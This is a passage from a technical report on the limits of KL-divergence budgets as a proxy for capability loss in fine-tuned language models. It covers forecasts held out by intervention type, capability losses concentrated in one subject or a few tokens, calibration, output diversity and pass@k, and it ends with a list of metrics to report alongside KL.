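3. Set aside every run of one kind, and fit a curve of loss against KL to the others.
4. Predict the losses of the runs set aside, and average the absolute errors.
5. Repeat for each kind, and compare the errors with those of a forecast that ignores KL.

If the interventions include a filter or a mask, the test should use reverse KL throughout, because forward KL can be infinite. Holding out random runs instead of whole kinds of intervention would make the forecast look more accurate than it is, because the data used to fit it would still contain near-copies of the test runs.

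The 18 runs from Chen and colleagues are enough for a small demonstration. They include only training methods, and KL is measured on the new task's prompts. The curve is loss = a√K, with one coefficient, because loss should in theory grow with the square root of KL when the reward's correlation with capability is fixed. The forecast without KL is the average loss of the runs used for fitting.

| Runs set aside | Average error using KL (points) | Average error without KL (points) |
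|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.6 | 18.6 |
| Self-SFT | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| SFT | 10.5 | 13.2 |
| Everything trained on Countdown | 45.1 | 12.6 |

KL correctly predicts that GRPO will lose far less than the supervised methods, though predicting no loss for GRPO would have been off by only 0.8 points. For the supervised methods, using KL reduces the forecast error by 2 to 3 points, but the remaining error is still around 10 points. For a new training task, using KL makes the forecast much worse, predicting losses of 76 to 96 points for supervised runs that lost 20 to 30.

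Measuring KL on different prompts should also help most in the Countdown row. If the explanation from Luo and colleagues is right, repeating the test with KL measured on the benchmark questions should sharply reduce the error there. If the error stays near 45 points, the choice of prompts was not the main problem. Either way, a developer who can accept a loss of two points needs a forecast error well below two points before using KL in place of the benchmark.

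## Losses that a divergence budget does not register

A forecast based on KL can fail even when KL is measured on the right prompts and reward errors are not heavy-tailed. KL adds up every change in the model's answers, including changes that don't matter, and it is usually averaged over prompts. Capability scores are averages too, and most record only whether a single answer is right. A model can therefore diverge a long way without getting worse, or lose something valuable while its average KL and accuracy both look fine.

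### A greeting that takes 40 nats

Suppose a company trains a model to open every answer with the same odd greeting, which has probability e⁻⁴⁰ under the reference model. After the greeting, the steered model continues exactly as the reference model would. By the chain rule, the greeting adds 40 nats of reverse KL and the rest of the answer adds none. If the greeting doesn't affect what follows, the answers and all benchmark scores stay the same.

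A budget of 10 nats per answer would rule out this harmless intervention but allow a model that refuses every request, as long as the reference model refuses each one at least once in 22,000 attempts.

Plotting KL by token position helps because it shows that all 40 nats fall on the opening sentence. But a refusal can produce the same pattern, so someone also has to read a few of the answers or grade them.

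### One lost subject

Suppose the steered model refuses every question on one subject, which makes up 1 percent of prompts, and matches the reference model on everything else. If the divergence is 10 nats on each refused prompt, the average over all prompts is only 0.1 nats, even though the model no longer answers any questions on that subject. An average of K nats allows a divergence of up to K/f nats on a subject that makes up a fraction f of prompts.

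This loss can also be hard to see in the overall score. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 10 of them on the lost subject, and the reference model got 7 of those 10 right. The refusals lower the score on that subject from 7 to zero, but they lower the overall score by only 0.7 percentage points. If another 100 questions change outcome at random, with gains and losses equally likely, the standard error of the change in overall score is 1.0 percentage point, so the drop is undetectable.

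A developer who checks the KL on individual prompts can detect the problem before anyone grades an answer. Here 99 percent of prompts have a KL of zero and the rest have a KL of 10 nats. But the sample has to include at least one prompt on the subject. A random sample of 100 prompts has a 37 percent chance of including none, and a sample of 300 has a 5 percent chance.

### A few decisive tokens

KL is often just as uneven within an answer. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, one with DAPO and the other, SimpleRL, with GRPO. At each token, the team measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original model and each trained version. This is the average of the two models' KL divergences from an even mixture of both, and it can't exceed ln 2 (0.69 nats), so the figures aren't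 comparable with KL.

On the trained models' answers to AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83 percent of token positions for DAPO and more than 98 percent for SimpleRL. DAPO has no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain why most of its positions stayed nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

The team then tested whether the few positions that did change caused the improvement. One model wrote the answer, but the other supplied the token wherever their next-token distributions differed by more than a threshold. The table shows how many tokens per answer had to change for the reference model to match the trained one, and for the trained model to fall to about the reference model's level.

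| Trained model and test | Trained model's tokens inserted | Reference model's accuracy | Reference model's tokens inserted | Trained model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2 → over 25 | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5 → under 8.3 |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3 → over 14 | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7 → under 4 |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2 → over 44 | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 → under 8.5 |
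| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5.0 → over 33 | 181 (9.9%) | 32.0 → under 4.5 |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so no single token was responsible. Most of the reference model's tokens looked reasonable in context, and some meant the same as the tokens they replaced, yet the trained model still made mistakes after them. Reading the answers therefore does not reliably show which tokens affect accuracy.

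A budget on average KL per token weights every position equally, although a nat at one of these positions can affect accuracy far more than a nat elsewhere. The experiment explains a gain, but a developer could locate a loss the same way, by putting the reference model's tokens back into the steered model's answers where the two models diverge most and checking whether accuracy recovers.

Safety training can also concentrate its divergence in a few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their pretrained versions. On harmful answers to 330 dangerous requests, KL was much higher at the first few tokens than later. A third model wrote the answers, so the per-token values don't add up to the KL for a whole answer.

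Sun and colleagues report an exception to this pattern, in which their safety training produced high KL throughout the answers to safety prompts and low KL on general ones. A word may also have a high KL merely because it tends to come first, which distorts comparisons between words. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the average KL at the positions where the word appears. For example, if "I" averages 2.0 nats and its positions average 1.8, only 0.2 nats are specific to the word.

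### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between a group's mean confidence and its accuracy, where answers are grouped by confidence and each group is weighted by its size.

Suppose a reference model assigns a probability of 40 percent to one of four options and 20 percent to each of the others. Steering raises the most probable option to 90 percent and lowers the others to 3.3 percent each, a reverse KL of 0.55 nats. If the test scores only the most probable option, accuracy can't change, but calibration can. If that option is right 40 percent of the time, the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.5. If it is right 90 percent of the time, the error falls from 0.5 to 0. The KL and the change in accuracy are the same in both cases.

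Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found large losses of calibration in real models. They compared pretrained models with the developers' instruction-tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, a harder form of MMLU:

| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, pretrained | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
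| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 | 32.8 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

The Gemma models' average confidence on GPQA rose from about 40 percent before tuning to over 90 percent after it, with little change in accuracy. Hu and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 among the earlier evidence of such overconfidence. The Gemma comparison covers all of the models' post-training, so it doesn't show how much of the damage comes from safety training.

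Their remedy is to average the weights of the two models. The 2026 version of the paper adds a safety test, ToxiGen, on which higher scores mean less toxic text. These are the results for Gemma-3-12B:

| Weight on the tuned model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | Instruction following | ToxiGen safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.22 | 40.7 | 43.3 |
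| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

At a weight of 0.4, the merged model is more accurate than either original and has less than half of the tuned model's calibration error, but it loses almost all of the safety gain. Even at 0.9, where instruction following is nearly intact, it loses two thirds of the safety gain, and its calibration error is only a fifth lower than the tuned model's. Hu and colleagues argue that a merged model is at least as safe as the pretrained one, which is already public. However, some of the merged Qwen models scored slightly below the pretrained one on ToxiGen, and matching the pretrained model's safety is little help to a developer who wanted a safer model.

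Temperature scaling, a gentler remedy, divides the model's raw scores by a single number chosen using questions with known answers. This changes the model's confidence but not which answer it ranks highest. Hu and colleagues object that the method needs labelled questions for each task and doesn't improve open-ended writing.

### Variety

Steering can also leave a model with fewer ways of answering well. Suppose the reference model gives correct answer A with probability 0.09 and correct answer B with probability 0.01, and is otherwise wrong. Here are three steered models that are always right:

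| Steered model | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 2.30 |
| Always A | 2.41 |
| A and B equally often | 2.81 |

Under a budget of 2.5 nats, the model can stop giving answer B entirely but can't give both answers equally often, so a tighter budget doesn't necessarily preserve variety.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace the problem to the tilted distribution itself. For any two answers,

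ln(tilted(y₁)/tilted(y₂)) = ln(ref(y₁)/ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/λ

With λ = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, so nearly all the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward. If two answers have equal rewards, the odds between them stay unchanged however weak the penalty is, as with the two refusal phrases earlier.

They also trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With ordinary training, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. The formula explains only part of this. The exact optimum would keep the starting model's odds, so no run should have come to favour 2. The training process must have narrowed the outputs further.

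Researchers disagree about what causes the narrowing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing average reward, and argues that the KL penalty only opposes it. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) blames reverse KL, which tends to favour a single peak of the target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this tendency matters when a model is too simple to match the target, as when a single bell curve is fitted to two peaks, but that language models are flexible enough to match both.

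They propose adding a bonus of λ × ln(ref(z)/ref(y)) to the reward for each good answer y, where z is the good answer that the reference model is most likely to give. The bonus cancels the reference model's preference, so the optimum gives all good answers equal probability. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs kept both numbers. On creative requests, a small Qwen model trained this way gave 4.1 to 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 after ordinary training, with standard errors of about 0.25. A measure of differences in meaning didn't improve.

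Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of lost diversity in a full training pipeline. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. They did this on 15 tasks, after each training stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. The Think model learned from long worked reasoning by two other models, and the Instruct model learned from a wider range of sources. The figures are percentages of the pretrained model's diversity.

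| Model | Change from SFT | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93 |

The Think and Instruct models had no KL penalty in their reinforcement learning stage, so a penalty there can't explain their loss of variety. Having the Think model answer without reasoning first didn't restore the variety.

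Some of the lost diversity was among incorrect answers, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. On instruction following, 83 percent of the drop in diversity remained, but on one programming benchmark only 38 percent did. In creative writing, the Think and Instruct models beat the pretrained model in over 97 percent of comparisons, although their stories were 63 percent less diverse. Scoring one answer at a time would miss that loss. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes the same point about training logs, where reward rises and KL levels off while the outputs become less diverse.

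### Success over repeated samples

Lost variety matters for capability when a user can draw many answers and check them, as with programs that have tests. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose the reference model solves each problem on 30 percent of attempts, while the steered model always solves 40 percent of the problems and never solves the rest. Accuracy on a single attempt rises from 30 to 40 percent, but pass@16 falls from 99.7 to 40 percent. This change requires an average divergence of only 0.70 nats per problem.

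Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported a milder version of this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better with few attempts, but the models they started from overtook them with many. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts per problem. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The team read the starting model's correct answers to very hard school arithmetic problems and found at least one with sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature to restore its randomness helped only slightly.

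Later results are more mixed:

- *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that reinforcement learning still helped at k = 128, by 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and 5 points on a programming benchmark. Its starting model had already had supervised training on reasoning.
- In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the starting model caught up on AIME at 7 billion parameters but not at 32 billion. Both sizes gained on logic puzzles even with many attempts. The paper warns that pass@k is sensitive to sampling settings.
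- *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that use tools. On one group of tasks, the trained model was slightly behind on a single attempt and 4 points ahead at k = 64.

Whether the starting model thinks before answering can matter more than any of these differences. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) drew 192 answers to each of 50 hard problems. In one grading, a model trained by reinforcement learning solved 26 of them without a separate thinking phase. The starting model solved 5 without that phase and 25 with it. Most of the apparent new ability was therefore already available from the starting model when it used a thinking phase.

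The effect of a KL penalty on pass@k is also unsettled. When Yue and colleagues added one with a strength of 0.001, pass@1 hardly changed, but pass@128 was much lower. The theory in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) implies that a penalty preserves some variety but lowers training accuracy, provided the starting model is reasonably capable. *The Choice of Divergence* reports that forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties improved both pass@1 and pass@k. *SAGE* retains the penalty but reshapes the reference distribution so that training doesn't keep reinforcing the solutions the model already prefers.

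### What to report beside KL

Most of these losses show up in measurements that reuse the answers a developer has already collected. Only repeated sampling requires many more.

- For KL across prompts, give the median, the 99th percentile and the maximum, as well as the mean for each subject. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, the top 1 percent is only 10 prompts, few enough to read.
- For KL within answers, give the mean at each token position and the share of the total that comes from the 5 percent of tokens with the highest values.
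- Give capability scores and refusal rates by subject. Testing 50 unaffected subjects at the 5 percent significance level produces 2.5 false alarms on average, so check any apparent loss on new questions.
- For calibration, give average confidence next to accuracy, the expected calibration error and the number of groups used to compute it.
- For repeated sampling, give pass@k at several values of k, and the number of distinct correct answers where a task has more than one. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are right, the unbiased estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 2 right answers out of 64, the estimate of pass@16 is 44 percent. Drawing 64 answers to 1,000 questions from both models takes 128,000 answers, so a developer may want to do this only for tasks where users will sample repeatedly.
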